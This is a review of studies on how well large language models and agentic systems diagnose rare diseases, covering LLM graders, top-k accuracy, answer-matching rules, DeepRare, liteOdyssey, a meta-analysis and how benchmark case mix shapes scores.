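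*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against replacing experts. It tested six open models on German hospital documents. Even a grader chosen for its close agreement with experts assigned a different rating category than they did in 57.2% of cases, and it scored the accuracy of report summaries 0.66 points too high on average. In a separate test of finding errors in letters to patients, the models missed between 10% and 87% of the major and critical errors, depending on the configuration.

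All six models also favored text written by AI. Experts comparing discharge summaries preferred the human-written one 84.6% of the time, while the selected grader did so 66.3% of the time. Grading by models like these is therefore a poor way to decide whether a chatbot's answers are better than a doctor's. Detailed rules in the prompt usually made numerical scores less accurate. Examples helped several models but made one worse at finding errors.

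Pakull and colleagues also warn that graders diverge most from experts on cases where the experts are unanimous. *MedKIT* (2026) seems to contradict this. On one of its tasks, GPT-4o's average error was 0.31 points when two clinicians agreed and 1.82 when they disagreed. Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different measures. Pakull and colleagues compared the whole spread of ratings, which heavily penalizes any deviation from a unanimous panel. In their study too, average error fell slightly as experts agreed more. Their warning is still relevant, because a grader that departs from a unanimous panel is probably wrong, whereas one that departs from a divided panel may simply match some of the experts.

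Model graders also rarely abstain when they can't judge an answer. The physicians in the study by Philipp and colleagues could abstain if they lacked the expertise, and their typical abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash, the best grader, never abstained in 19,000 ratings. This is a particular risk with very rare diseases, where a model may have too little information to recognize a false statement but will still score it. A reference answer written and dated by a specialist would reduce the risk, and the specialist would write one answer per question instead of scoring every chatbot's reply.

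## Naming the disease from a case description

Published accuracies for naming a disease from a case description range from under 1% to about 90%. Much of this variation comes from how far down a model's list the correct disease can appear, and how closely the model's name for it must match the official one, to count as correct.

### First place or first five

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct disease is among the first k names given. It cannot fall as k increases, and it often rises substantially.

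In *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four models 152 cases of 66 rare diseases from a Chinese case repository. They removed genetic results, biopsies and other findings that would reveal the diagnosis, and kept the history, the examination and routine laboratory tests. Each model ranked its five most likely diagnoses. The table adds up the published results for each rank.

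| Correct disease in | First place | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 77.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemini Advanced | 51.3% | 61.8% | 67.8% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 46.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 36.8% | 50.0% | 57.2% |

Ao and colleagues call the last column "accuracy". The models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them change. ChatGPT-4o leads Llama by 9 percentage points on top-1 and by 6 on top-5. Claude's top-1 figure is slightly higher than ChatGPT-4o's top-5 figure, so someone who compared those two numbers would conclude that the two models were about equal.

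Which column matters depends on how the list will be used. A geneticist who can check all five candidates with one sequencing test loses little if the right one is fourth. A parent reading the same list at home sees five frightening diseases, at least four of them wrong, and has no way to tell which, if any, is right.

Some researchers give partial credit for lower places. Ao and colleagues award 5 points for first place, 4 for second and so on down to 1 for fifth, and Claude averaged 3.74 out of 5. Mean reciprocal rank, another common measure, awards 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. It penalizes second place much more heavily, so the same models can rank differently under the two measures.

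### A baseline of one nephrologist

All four models easily beat the study's "human physicians" score of 26.3%, which came from a single kidney specialist. Ao and colleagues recruited three senior kidney specialists, each with more than 15 years of experience, but two withdrew because the cases were so complex. The third finished all 152 cases and had the correct disease somewhere on the list in 40 of them.

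The cases included amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, autoimmune encephalitis and inherited disorders of metabolism, and a nephrologist would normally refer most of these patients elsewhere. The nephrologist sometimes couldn't think of five diagnoses, while the models always listed five. Ao and colleagues list the single specialty and the small number of physicians among their limitations, but still conclude that the models surpassed human professionals. The published confidence interval, 20.0% to 33.6%, accounts only for chance in which cases were included, and not for how much doctors differ from one another, which can't be measured from one doctor's results.

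The 26.3% is therefore an unfair estimate of what doctors can do. It's a more reasonable estimate of how they do when a patient ends up in the wrong department, as many people with rare diseases do. Even then, a doctor would normally order further tests or ask a colleague.

### What counts as a match

Ao and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether a model's answer named the right disease. The omission matters because a scorer needs rules for synonyms, subtypes and closely related diseases.

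Synonyms are relatively easy to score, but the scorer has to know or look up that two names refer to the same disease. In *Evaluating large language models on medical, lay-language, and self-reported descriptions*, Flaharty, Hu and colleagues (2024) correctly treated Riley-Day syndrome and "hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy, type III" as one disease.

Subtypes are harder to identify. Bardet-Biedl syndrome, which affects sight, weight and the kidneys, among other things, can result from changes in any of at least 22 genes, and databases number the forms separately. Nobody can reliably tell type 14 from the others by symptoms alone, so a scorer who requires the correct number will mark down a model or a doctor for an unavoidable error.

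Accepting a broader name solves that problem, but the rule has to stop somewhere. Zampatti, Farro and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Neurogenetics*, tested chatbots on six inherited diseases of the nerves and muscles. When the questions described a disease by its rarer signs, GPT-4o named it in 3 of 12 cases. In 8 of the 12 it suggested some genetic disorder, which would at least prompt a neurologist to call a geneticist. Its accuracy on those questions is 25% or 67%, depending on how broad an answer counts. (With the commonest signs, it named the disease in 8 of 12.)

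Scorers disagree most about near misses. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) describes a published hospital case in which a pregnant woman had a heart attack, probably from a tear in a coronary artery. GPT-4 suggested peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle around childbirth, which fits the organ and the circumstances but is the wrong disease. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman, in which two scorers of such cases agreed on only 66% of their scores. If two physicians disagree that often, a difference of several points between studies may come from the scorers.

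### 5,213 cases scored by rule

Reese and colleagues wanted to remove the scorer's opinion from the process entirely and to compare language models with Exomiser, a conventional program that many genetics laboratories use. Exomiser compares a patient's symptoms with stored profiles of known diseases. It normally also uses the patient's DNA sequence, but here it received only the symptoms, as the models did.

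1. Each case was a structured record of a published patient. It gave the patient's sex, age and age at onset, along with the signs that doctors had found or ruled out, all written in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary for symptoms and signs. The 5,213 cases covered 378 genetic diseases.
2. A program turned each record into a short description by filling in a template, leaving out the diagnosis. The results for the three OpenAI models come from this wording. For the other four, Reese and colleagues report results from prompts modelled on earlier work with each model, which performed better than the template.
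3. Each of seven models returned a list of possible diseases. Exomiser received the original record.
4. Software matched every disease name to an entry in Mondo, a catalogue that links the names and codes different databases use for the same disease. It looked for an exact name or synonym first, then for the closest entry above a set threshold. It found an entry for 94.0% of the names.
5. An answer was correct if it was the same entry as the true diagnosis, an equivalent one, or a close broader one. "Geleophysic dysplasia" therefore counted for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2.
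6. The software recorded the highest place on the list with a correct answer.

| Correct disease in | First place | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, symptoms only | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview, the best language model | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B, the best medical model | 19% | 28% | 31% |

These results are for 2024 models and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came out soon after. Exomiser led o1-preview by 12 percentage points when only the first-ranked disease counted, and by 22 when any of the first ten did. When o1-preview didn't rank the correct disease first, it seldom listed it lower down, so a study that reports only top-1 accuracy understates Exomiser's advantage for a doctor who reads the whole list. Extra medical training didn't help. Meditron3 did worse than all four general models, and MedFound-176B, another medical model, was right in about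 0.1% of cases. Reese and colleagues couldn't get the version of MedFound that its developers had tuned for diagnosis.

The main strength of this method is that anyone can repeat it and get the same scores. However, a matching program can link a name to the wrong entry, and names with no entry can't earn credit. Reese and colleagues note that they didn't try to tune the models or their prompts, that the records may be incomplete, and that many of the data came from tables in the original articles, with no narrative to give a model. Several of the researchers also develop Exomiser, and the records use the vocabulary that Exomiser takes as input. Exomiser beat these models at matching lists of symptoms to genetic diseases, but the study didn't compare them on a doctor's ordinary notes, which Exomiser can't read until someone turns them into HPO terms.

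### Textbook descriptions and gene names

Two studies from September 2024 look contradictory until one sees what each asked for.

Flaharty and colleagues wrote questions about 63 genetic conditions, each with two to five characteristic signs. Reese and colleagues call these questions "textbook-like" and give the top-10 accuracy as 81% to 89%. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study Finds Large Language Models Are Less Accurate Analyzing Patient-Written Summaries*, initial accuracy ranged from 21% to 90% across the ten language models tested, and larger models generally did better. NIH's *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions* reports that accuracy fell when everyday words replaced the medical terms, though seven of the ten models still did better than a Google search.

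The team then asked patients at the NIH Clinical Center, the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, to describe their own conditions in anything from a sentence to a few paragraphs. No model got more than 21% of these descriptions right, far below the textbook figure. The wording may not be the only reason for the drop, since patients at a research hospital probably have more obscure diseases than those in the textbook test, which included well-known ones. But this is the closest test so far of what happens when someone types their own symptoms into a chatbot.

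Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, required the name of the faulty gene. They gave GPT-4 and four other models the symptoms of 276 people with a known genetic diagnosis and asked for ten or fifty candidate genes. GPT-4 did best, with the right gene among its ten in 13.9% of cases and among its fifty in 17.0%. (Reese and colleagues quote 13.9%, 11.7% and 12.1% from this study in different places. In the original, 13.9% is GPT-4's top-10 accuracy, and 12.1% is an average over many settings that leaves out incomplete lists.)

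Asking for a gene avoids arguments over synonyms, since each gene has one official symbol that a program can check. But a model that recognizes Bardet-Biedl syndrome still has to choose among 22 or more genes, and a list of ten can't include them all. Scoring by gene can also give a model full credit for the wrong diagnosis, since one gene can be linked to several diseases. *LMNA*, for example, is linked to 11.

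The models also repeatedly listed the same well-known genes. *FOXG1* appeared in 22% of the top-10 lists, although none of the patients had a fault in it. The GPT models never listed *TAF1*, the gene responsible in 14 of the 276 people, and conventional tools usually did best on those 14. GPT-3.5 sometimes started with a real gene, *OPA1*, and continued the numbering as far as *OPA50*, inventing genes along the way.

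Kim and colleagues also report that GPT-4 did better with HPO terms than with ordinary text. Counting only completed lists, its top-50 accuracy was 20.7% with terms and 12.5% with text. An effect of format would matter to patients, who don't write in HPO terms, but the whole difference could be due to the different mixtures of people in the two sets. GPT-4 almost never found the gene for patients taken from one genetics journal, and these patients accounted for 72 of the 125 text descriptions but only 78 of the 276 term lists.

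The two studies' results are compatible because the tasks differed. Accuracy was close to 90% when the description was easy and any accepted name for the disease counted, and 14% when the cases were real patients and a gene symbol was required. Neither figure is much use for predicting the other, and the models tested in both studies are now several generations old.

### DeepRare and five physicians

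The systems with the highest published scores don't rely on a language model's memory. DeepRare is the best known. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

DeepRare first turns a patient's notes into HPO terms. It then searches the web, the medical literature and a collection of solved cases for patients with similar signs, and runs several conventional diagnostic programs. A language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, uses all of this to draft a list of diseases. DeepRare then looks up each disease to check whether the evidence supports it. If the evidence supports none of them, it goes back and collects more information. The output is a ranked list with references for each suggestion.

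Given only symptoms, DeepRare put the correct disease first in an average of 57.2% of cases, compared with 33.4% for the next best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode. The average seems to count each data set equally, so a set of 40 published cases, on which DeepRare scored 78%, counts as much as a set of 1,875 hospital cases, on which it scored 29%. Most of DeepRare's advantage comes from what it adds to the underlying model, and little comes from the choice of model. GPT-4o went from 26.1% alone to 54.7% inside DeepRare, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 27.0% to 56.9%.

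Zhao, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer matched the true disease. They report that language models generally beat conventional programs when both had only symptoms. This result is also hard to compare with that of Reese and colleagues, but it doesn't directly contradict it, because the conventional programs tested were PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, not Exomiser.

To compare DeepRare with doctors, the team recruited five physicians, each with at least ten years of experience in rare diseases, and gave them the same lists of HPO terms as DeepRare. The team started with 200 outpatient cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai and dropped those that the physicians considered impossible to judge from so little information, which left 163. The physicians could use search engines and reference works but no AI, and could give up to five diagnoses.

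| Correct disease in | First place | First five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRare | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Five physicians, average | 54.6% | 65.6% |

These physicians are a much better baseline than a single nephrologist because they knew the field and had their books. The difference in how often the correct disease was ranked first was about 16 cases. The top-5 gap is harder to interpret because the instructions let a confident physician list fewer than five diseases.

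The strongest objection is that a list of terms leaves out the order in which symptoms appeared, how severe they were, and everything a doctor notices by looking at the patient. Zhao, Wu and colleagues acknowledge part of this loss, explaining that DeepRare normally keeps the original notes alongside the terms to make up for details of timing and context that the conversion drops. The physicians had only the terms, a format that suits software and that few doctors ever diagnose from. A fairer test would have given both sides the notes, though DeepRare might still have won.

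The preprint describes DeepRare as the first computational model to surpass expert physicians at this task. That claim is hard to accept because Mao, Huang and colleagues had earlier titled their paper on PhenoBrain *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*. PhenoBrain was also one of the programs that DeepRare beat, which suggests that whether a program is "better than experts" depends heavily on the experts and the cases.

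The abstract in *Nature* (2026) reports 95.4% agreement from experts on DeepRare's "reasoning chains", but in the full study this figure is the share of references that physicians judged reliable and relevant to DeepRare's conclusion. A wrong diagnosis could therefore score well if it came with good references for the wrong disease. However, some of the references marked as errors were irrelevant ones that followed from a wrong diagnosis. The rest were web addresses that DeepRare had made up.

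Three specialists also examined 200 cases in which the correct disease was missing from DeepRare's first five.

| Type of failure | Share of 200 failures |
|---|---|
| Gave too much weight to vague signs and too little to telling ones | 41.0% |
| Named a disease that looks almost the same | 38.5% |
| Named a different disease with a related cause | 15.5% |
| Reasoned from a false fact | 2.5% |
| Misused the evidence it had found | 2.5% |

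In more than half of these failures, the answer given was a disease closely related to the correct one. For instance, DeepRare often confused CTCF-related disorder with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, and symptoms alone may not distinguish the two. Some of these answers would have counted as correct under a looser matching rule. They would still be wrong for a family that wants to know the risk to another child, because related diseases can be inherited differently.

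Adding DNA data resolves many such cases. For 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital with sequencing results, DeepRare's top-1 accuracy rose from 39.9% with symptoms alone to 69.1% with DNA data added. For 162 children at a hospital in Hunan, it rose from 33.3% to 63.6%. Exomiser, a conventional program, reached 55.9% at Xinhua and 58.0% in Hunan with the same data. DeepRare runs Exomiser as one of its tools, so its lead reflects what a language model can add to the conventional program. Adding DNA data raised DeepRare's accuracy by about 30 points at both hospitals, far more than its lead over Exomiser.

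### 2026 models on the same case collection

Reese and colleagues took their cases from Phenopacket Store, a public collection that has since grown to 10,374 patients. Two teams have tested models from 2026 on it.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, sampled 2,000 of these cases and looked separately at diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000. For these diseases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a very large open model, ranked the right disease first in 18.6% of cases, and in 22.4% with its reasoning mode on. On cases that both modes completed, reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points. The best of eight small models that a hospital could run on its own computers scored 4.6%. A simple program that measures the overlap between a patient's signs and stored disease profiles scored 25.6%, but its lead over DeepSeek was not statistically significant.

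Exomiser, again without DNA data, scored 13.3% in the study by Jiang and colleagues, against 35.5% in the study by Reese and colleagues. The gap comes from differences in method, not a decline in the program. Jiang and colleagues included only the rarer diseases and scored Exomiser on its ranking of genes, while Reese and colleagues scored it on diseases and accepted broader names.

Jiang and colleagues also asked whether a model's confidence could pick out the answers worth trusting. There is a simple limit. If a model is right in a share p of all cases, and a doctor acts only on the share c in which it is most confident, then

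accuracy on the selected cases ≤ p ÷ c

A small model that is right in 4.6% of cases can be right in at most 46% of the tenth of cases where it is most confident, even if its confidence sorts the cases perfectly. In practice, confidence sorts them much less well, and the small models were badly overconfident about the rarer diseases, so asking such a model how sure it is won't make up for a poor list. This limit doesn't matter for DeepSeek, which has enough correct answers to fill its most confident tenth.

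The second team gave models a procedure to follow. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) presents liteOdyssey, which combines written instructions for a language model with a set of medical databases it can search. Clinicians wrote the first version of the instructions from their own practice. A model then worked through 50 practice cases, a second model looked for the step where each failed case went wrong, and clinicians decided which corrections to keep. The instructions have the model start from the most specific signs, collect candidate genes, argue for and against each disease, and search again if something remains unexplained.

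| Correct disease first, GPT-5.4 | Model alone | With liteOdyssey |
|---|---|---|
| 873 Phenopacket Store cases | 22.9% | 59.6% |
| 370 cases from LIRICAL, another public set | 35.1% | 58.6% |

GPT-5.4's 22.9% can't be compared with o1-preview's 23.6% to measure two years of progress, because Nguyen, Gray and colleagues deliberately included many recently described diseases and used a language model, rather than the Mondo rule, to judge the matches. GPT-5.4, a strong 2026 model, still missed most of these diseases when it answered from memory with a list of signs, but it found most of them when it had good sources. For diseases with no link to an Orphanet entry, many of which are probably too new for the model to know well, its accuracy rose from 10.7% to 60.7%. Some of this gain might come from finding the published reports on which the cases are based.

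The choice of model mattered much less when the models had the same instructions and tools. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 57.6% on LIRICAL, one point below GPT-5.4. A small Qwen model that activates 3 billion parameters at a time reached 57.2% on Phenopacket Store, though it fell to 40.3% on LIRICAL and sometimes got stuck in a loop without finishing. A ranking of models tested on their own may therefore be a poor guide to how they perform as part of a diagnostic system.

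Accuracy is lower for patients who are harder to diagnose. The same team tested GPT-5.3 on 515 people from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US program for patients whose diseases ordinary medical work-ups have failed to identify. Alone, the model ranked the eventual diagnosis first in 16.7% of cases. With an adapted version of the instructions, it ranked the diagnosis first in 20.4% of cases and among its top five in 31.8%. The 20.4% figure is a third of the accuracy on published cases, but one correct answer in five could be valuable for people whom many doctors had already failed to diagnose.

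### Effect on doctors' own diagnoses

Most patients won't act on a chatbot's list of possible diagnoses without a doctor, so it may be more useful to ask whether the list improves the doctor's diagnosis. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at West China Hospital in Chengdu, after testing the models alone.

Seven models received the Chinese-language admission records of 158 patients with nine rare blood diseases, with diagnostic statements removed. The records had never been public. o1-preview did best, listing the correct disease among its first ten in 70.3% of cases, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.577. The abstract doesn't give top-1 accuracy, but these two figures imply that it was between 45%, if every correct disease listed below first place came second, and 56%, if they all came tenth.

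Yu and colleagues describe the 70.3% as similar to the physicians' accuracy. The hospital's doctors were completely right or on the right track in 59.5% of their first diagnoses on admission. But an admission diagnosis is closer to a first choice than to a list of ten, so it is better compared with o1-preview's 45% to 56%. Even that comparison is rough, because the doctors got credit for being on the right track, while the model had to capture the essential features of the disease. The models also tended to fail on the same patients as the doctors, which limits how much they can help when a doctor is stuck.

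Which diseases appear in a single list also depends partly on chance. When Yu and colleagues asked for each list five times, ChatGPT-4o's lists overlapped so little that two lists of ten would typically share only two or three diseases.

In the second part, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases each. Seven had recently finished their training, seven were senior doctors in other fields, and fourteen were hematologists, half of them consultants. Each physician gave a diagnosis after reading the admission record, again after seeing ChatGPT-o1's ten suggestions, and a third time after seeing its reasoning.

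After seeing the list, both groups of doctors without specialist training in blood diseases improved significantly and no longer differed significantly from the hematologists. The hematologists, who had started from a higher level, didn't improve significantly. Showing the reasoning along with the list had no measurable added benefit. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered the cases without AI, so some of the improvement might have come from a second look, though that is unlikely to explain why it appeared mainly among non-specialists.

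When the correct disease was missing from the list, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. The odds of this were about 46 times as high as when the list contained the disease, but with so few cases the confidence interval runs from 6 to more than 5,800. Part of the effect is unavoidable, since a list without the right answer can't supply it. The danger is that a doctor who had the right disease will drop it after reading the list. Yu and colleagues say this happened, but their analysis combines these cases with answers that didn't change, so it can't show how often a wrong list does harm rather than merely failing to help. Doctors who read the model's reasoning did no better with the wrong lists than they had before.

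## How the choice of diseases and cases changes the score

GPT-4o, working alone, put the right disease first in 46.1% of the Chinese cases collected by Ao and colleagues. In two other studies in the meta-analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, it scored 46.0% on 100 cases from RareBench and 19.9% on 4,917 cases from Phenopacket Store. The prompts and the rules for accepting an answer also differed, so the cases may not explain the whole gap. Still, the same model's scores differed by 26 percentage points, twice Claude's lead over the runner-up in Ao and colleagues' study.

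### What the meta-analysis pooled

Nguyen and colleagues searched six databases for studies from January 2020 to February 2026, screened 564 records and kept 15 studies. To qualify, a study had to use a language model for the main diagnostic work, cover more than ten cases and report top-1 accuracy. From each study they took at most two results on the same cases, one for a model alone and one for a system with added help, which gave 19 results. When a paper reported several figures, they used the one in the abstract, which tends to favor good results. For example, Ao and colleagues tested four models, but the pool includes only the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.5%.

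The total of 39,529 cases is larger than the number of patients. Four studies ran two systems on the same cases, and the total includes those 10,126 cases twice. Two more studies drew on Phenopacket Store, so their patients overlap as well.

| Group | Results | Pooled top-1 accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 43.3% | 35.1–51.6% |
| Systems with added help | 8 | 52.5% | 42.0–62.9% |
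| Models alone | 11 | 35.4% | 30.6–40.4% |
| Tested on RareBench | 6 | 52.0% | 40.7–63.2% |
| Tested on Phenopacket Store | 2 | 21.7% | 18.2–25.5% |

The 19 results run from 19.3%, for Llama 3.3 on US hospital records, to 82.0%, for a multi-step system called MEDDxAgent on 100 RareBench cases. The usual measure of such disagreement (heterogeneity) is I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain:

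I² = (Q − df) ÷ Q

Q adds up how far the results lie from their average, giving more weight to larger studies, and df is the number of results minus one, here 18. If the results differed only by chance, Q would be around 18 and I² near zero. The reported I² is 99.6%, which implies a Q of about 4,500.

Part of the reason is that some of the studies are very large. With 5,213 cases, chance moves an accuracy by little more than one percentage point in either direction, so even a modest difference between two such studies is almost certainly real. I² therefore doesn't measure how large the differences are. For that, the more useful figure is τ², the variance of the true accuracies between studies, which Nguyen and colleagues give as 0.134. It applies to a transformed scale, x = 2 arcsin √p, on which 43.3% becomes 1.44. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.084 on that scale.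 The range in which a new study of the same kind should fall 95% of the time is then roughly

1.44 ± 2.11 × √(0.134 + 0.084²) = 0.64 to 2.23

where 2.11 is the standard multiplier for this number of results. Converted back, that is 10% to 81%.

The published interval of 35.1% to 51.6% is much narrower than the range of 10% to 81% because it concerns the average of all such studies. That average is fairly stable, staying between 41.1% and 44.7% when any one result is left out. But a hospital learns very little from the wider range about how a system would do on its own patients. Nguyen and colleagues advise treating the pooled figure as a description of past tests, not as a prediction.

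The meta-analysis had two planned explanations for the spread in scores, and neither accounted for it well. Systems with added help did better than models alone (p = 0.004), but I² stayed above 95% within each group, and the results for models alone still ranged from 19.3% to 64.5%. Systems given ordinary clinical text scored 47.3% and those given lists of standardized symptoms scored 39.6%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.35). The researchers did not look at which cases each study had used until after these analyses.

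### RareBench and Phenopacket Store

*RareBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,185 cases of 421 diseases. About half are records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. The other 1,122 come from four public sources. More than half of those (624) are from RAMEDIS, a database of inherited metabolic diseases, and another 370 are from LIRICAL, a set of published cases collected by the developers of the diagnostic program of the same name. The researchers removed records with an uncertain diagnosis or fewer than three symptoms, which makes the remaining cases easier than those in an ordinary clinic. GPT-4 ranked the correct disease first in 32.3% of all cases.

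Phenopacket Store, from which Reese and colleagues took their cases, contains no unpublished hospital records and far more diseases that almost nobody has.

Nguyen and colleagues stress that the 30-point gap between the two benchmarks is larger than the gap between systems with and without added help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Phenopacket Store, because both of its results come from models without added help, while the six RareBench results appear to include two systems with it, at 55.9% and 82.0%. The other four average about 44%, so a fairer gap is around 22 points. Studies that tested on RareBench also used different sets of cases. One used all 2,185, another used 100, and a third used 200 from RAMEDIS alone.

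To see whether rarity could explain the gap, the team used Orphanet to look up how common each benchmark's diseases are. The table shows the share of those diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in a million, next to the accuracies of models working alone.

| Set of cases | Cases | Diseases | Ultra-rare diseases | Top-1 accuracy, models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cases (Ao and colleagues) | 152 | 66 | 1.7% | 64.5% |
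| RAMEDIS (part of RareBench) | 624 | 74 | about 5% | 35.5–42.5% |
| RareBench as a whole | 1,122–2,185 | 301–421 | 29.3% | 14.6–46.0% |
| MAC Medline (recent case reports) | 302 | 301 | 30.1% | 16.2–19.7% |
| LIRICAL (part of RareBench) | 370 | 252 | about 45% | 25.7–38.1% |
| Phenopacket Store | 4,917–5,980 | 360–694 | 52.8% | 15.4–23.6% |

(Chen, Wang and colleagues count 63 diseases in RAMEDIS, not 74.)

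### What the mix of cases can do to a score

Suppose a model is right on 60% of cases of better-known rare diseases and 15% of cases of ultra-rare ones. If u is the share of ultra-rare cases in a test, its score is

60% × (1 − u) + 15% × u

The same model scores 59% when 1.7% of the cases are ultra-rare, as in the Chinese set; 47% when 29.3% are, as in RareBench; and 36% when 52.8% are, as in Phenopacket Store.

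The mix of diseases can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model is more accurate than the first on both kinds of disease, at 65% and 20%. If its developers test it on the set with 52.8% ultra-rare cases, it scores 41% and will look 18 points worse than the first model to anyone who compares the two published figures.

The right mix of cases depends on who will use the score. If 84.5% of the diseases are ultra-rare, as in Orphanet, a test with one case from each disease would give the first model a score of 22%. A test on unselected patients would give it at least 51%, because the more common rare diseases account for about 80% of patients. The first score is closer to what a laboratory that specializes in unsolved cases needs, and the second is closer to what a typical patient with a rare disease needs.

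### Does rarity explain the spread?

In the table, accuracy tends to fall as the share of ultra-rare diseases rises. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a line through the benchmarks and found a drop of 5.8 percentage points for every 10-point rise in that share. The line predicts a drop of about 30 points from the Chinese cases to Phenopacket Store. It accounts for 55% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.55).

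This is suggestive, but the line is based on only a handful of benchmarks, and the team chose the analysis after the planned ones had failed. The Chinese cases, at one end of the line, seem to be represented by Claude's score of 64.5%. The other three models in that study scored lower, and using any of their scores would make the line flatter. A trend across benchmarks also can't show that the ultra-rare cases are the ones that models get wrong.

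Better evidence comes from testing the same models on both common and rare diseases. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four Chinese models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that attacks cartilage in places such as the ears, nose and windpipe. Given the patient's history, the models ranked COPD first in 82% to 89% of its cases, but relapsing polychondritis first in only 7% to 36% of its cases. With one disease of each kind, this large gap could reflect something other than rarity. For example, COPD affects mainly the lungs and has a familiar pattern, while relapsing polychondritis can affect several organs at once.

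The models' mistakes suggest that a bias toward common diseases was only part of the problem. Wang, Yang and Guo identified 61 errors in the models' wrong final diagnoses in cases of relapsing polychondritis. In nine, the model identified signs of the rare disease but diagnosed a common one. In 21, it failed to account for findings that should have ruled out its answer.

GPT-5.4's results on Phenopacket Store suggest that it lacks information about obscure diseases. Working alone, it scored 10.7% on the 150 cases whose diseases Nguyen, Gray and colleagues could not link to Orphanet, while their totals imply about 25% on the other 723. The difference disappeared when it used liteOdyssey's instructions and databases. If the obscure diseases had been harder to distinguish by their symptoms, some of the gap would probably have remained even with the databases.

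### Where rarity falls short

Rarity alone doesn't explain other comparisons. MAC Medline and RareBench have nearly the same share of ultra-rare diseases, 30.1% and 29.3%, but the best models working alone scored 16% to 20% on MAC Medline and 32% to 46% on RareBench. RAMEDIS and LIRICAL differ by about 40 points in their ultra-rare share, for which the fitted line predicts a 23-point drop in accuracy, but their actual ranges overlap, at 35.5–42.5% and 25.7–38.1%.

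GPT-5.4, working alone, scored 12 points lower on Phenopacket Store than on LIRICAL, with the same prompt and grading method. The ultra-rare shares of the two datasets differ by only about 8 points, which would account for a drop of 4 or 5 points. The selection included extra unlinked diseases, but the drop is still about 10 points without those 150 cases.

A simple calculation also suggests that the mix of diseases can't account for all of GPT-4o's decline. Its 46.1% on the Chinese cases implies an accuracy of at most 47% on better-known diseases. On a set in which 52.8% of cases are ultra-rare, it should then score about 22% even if it missed every ultra-rare case, but it scored 19.9%. The gap is small, but the 22% estimate assumes total failure on ultra-rare diseases, and models do recognize some of them.

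The 52.8% is a share of diseases, but that calculation treats it as a share of cases. It must also describe only the diseases that Nguyen and colleagues could match to Orphanet, which were 49.1% of those in Phenopacket Store. Depending on the unmatched diseases, the true share of ultra-rare diseases could be anywhere from 26% to 77%. For RareBench, where they matched 90.7%, it is between 27% and 36%. Phenopacket Store probably does contain more ultra-rare diseases, because diseases missing from a catalogue are unlikely to be common ones, but its place on the fitted line is very uncertain.

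Jeon and colleagues also found no significant difference between four diseases in the ratings of answers to patients' questions, but four diseases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### What models know about 10,892 diseases

The broadest test of the idea used no patients. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the name of each of Orphanet's 10,892 diseases, asked for its main symptoms and the genes that cause it, and compared the answers with lists compiled by experts.

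The models did better on genes than on symptoms. For the typical disease, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 64% of the known genes and GPT-4o 61%, while four open models named between 35% and 50%. The team scored symptoms with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of symptoms on both the model's list and the reference list by the number on either. Two lists of 15 symptoms with three in common would score 3 ÷ 27, or 0.11. The median was below 0.10 for all six models. On a measure that also gives credit for related symptoms, where 1 is a perfect match, Claude and GPT-4o scored about 0.55 and the open models about 0.40.

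Neither measure of symptom knowledge varied meaningfully with how common the disease was. Scores for Leydig cell hypoplasia, an ultra-rare disorder of male sexual development, were about as high as those for tuberous sclerosis complex, which is far better known. Groza and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that models' knowledge of a disease simply reflects how often it appears on the web. They do not report whether recall of genes varies with rarity.

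The finding counts against the idea that models are less accurate about rarer diseases, but it has limits. Only 4,281 of the 10,892 diseases had a symptom list in Orphanet for comparison, and the most obscure diseases are probably the most likely to lack one. The Jaccard scores were already so low that they could not have fallen much further for rarer diseases. Scores on the forgiving measure could have fallen further, but a model can earn partial credit on it by listing symptoms such as developmental delay, which are common to many genetic diseases.

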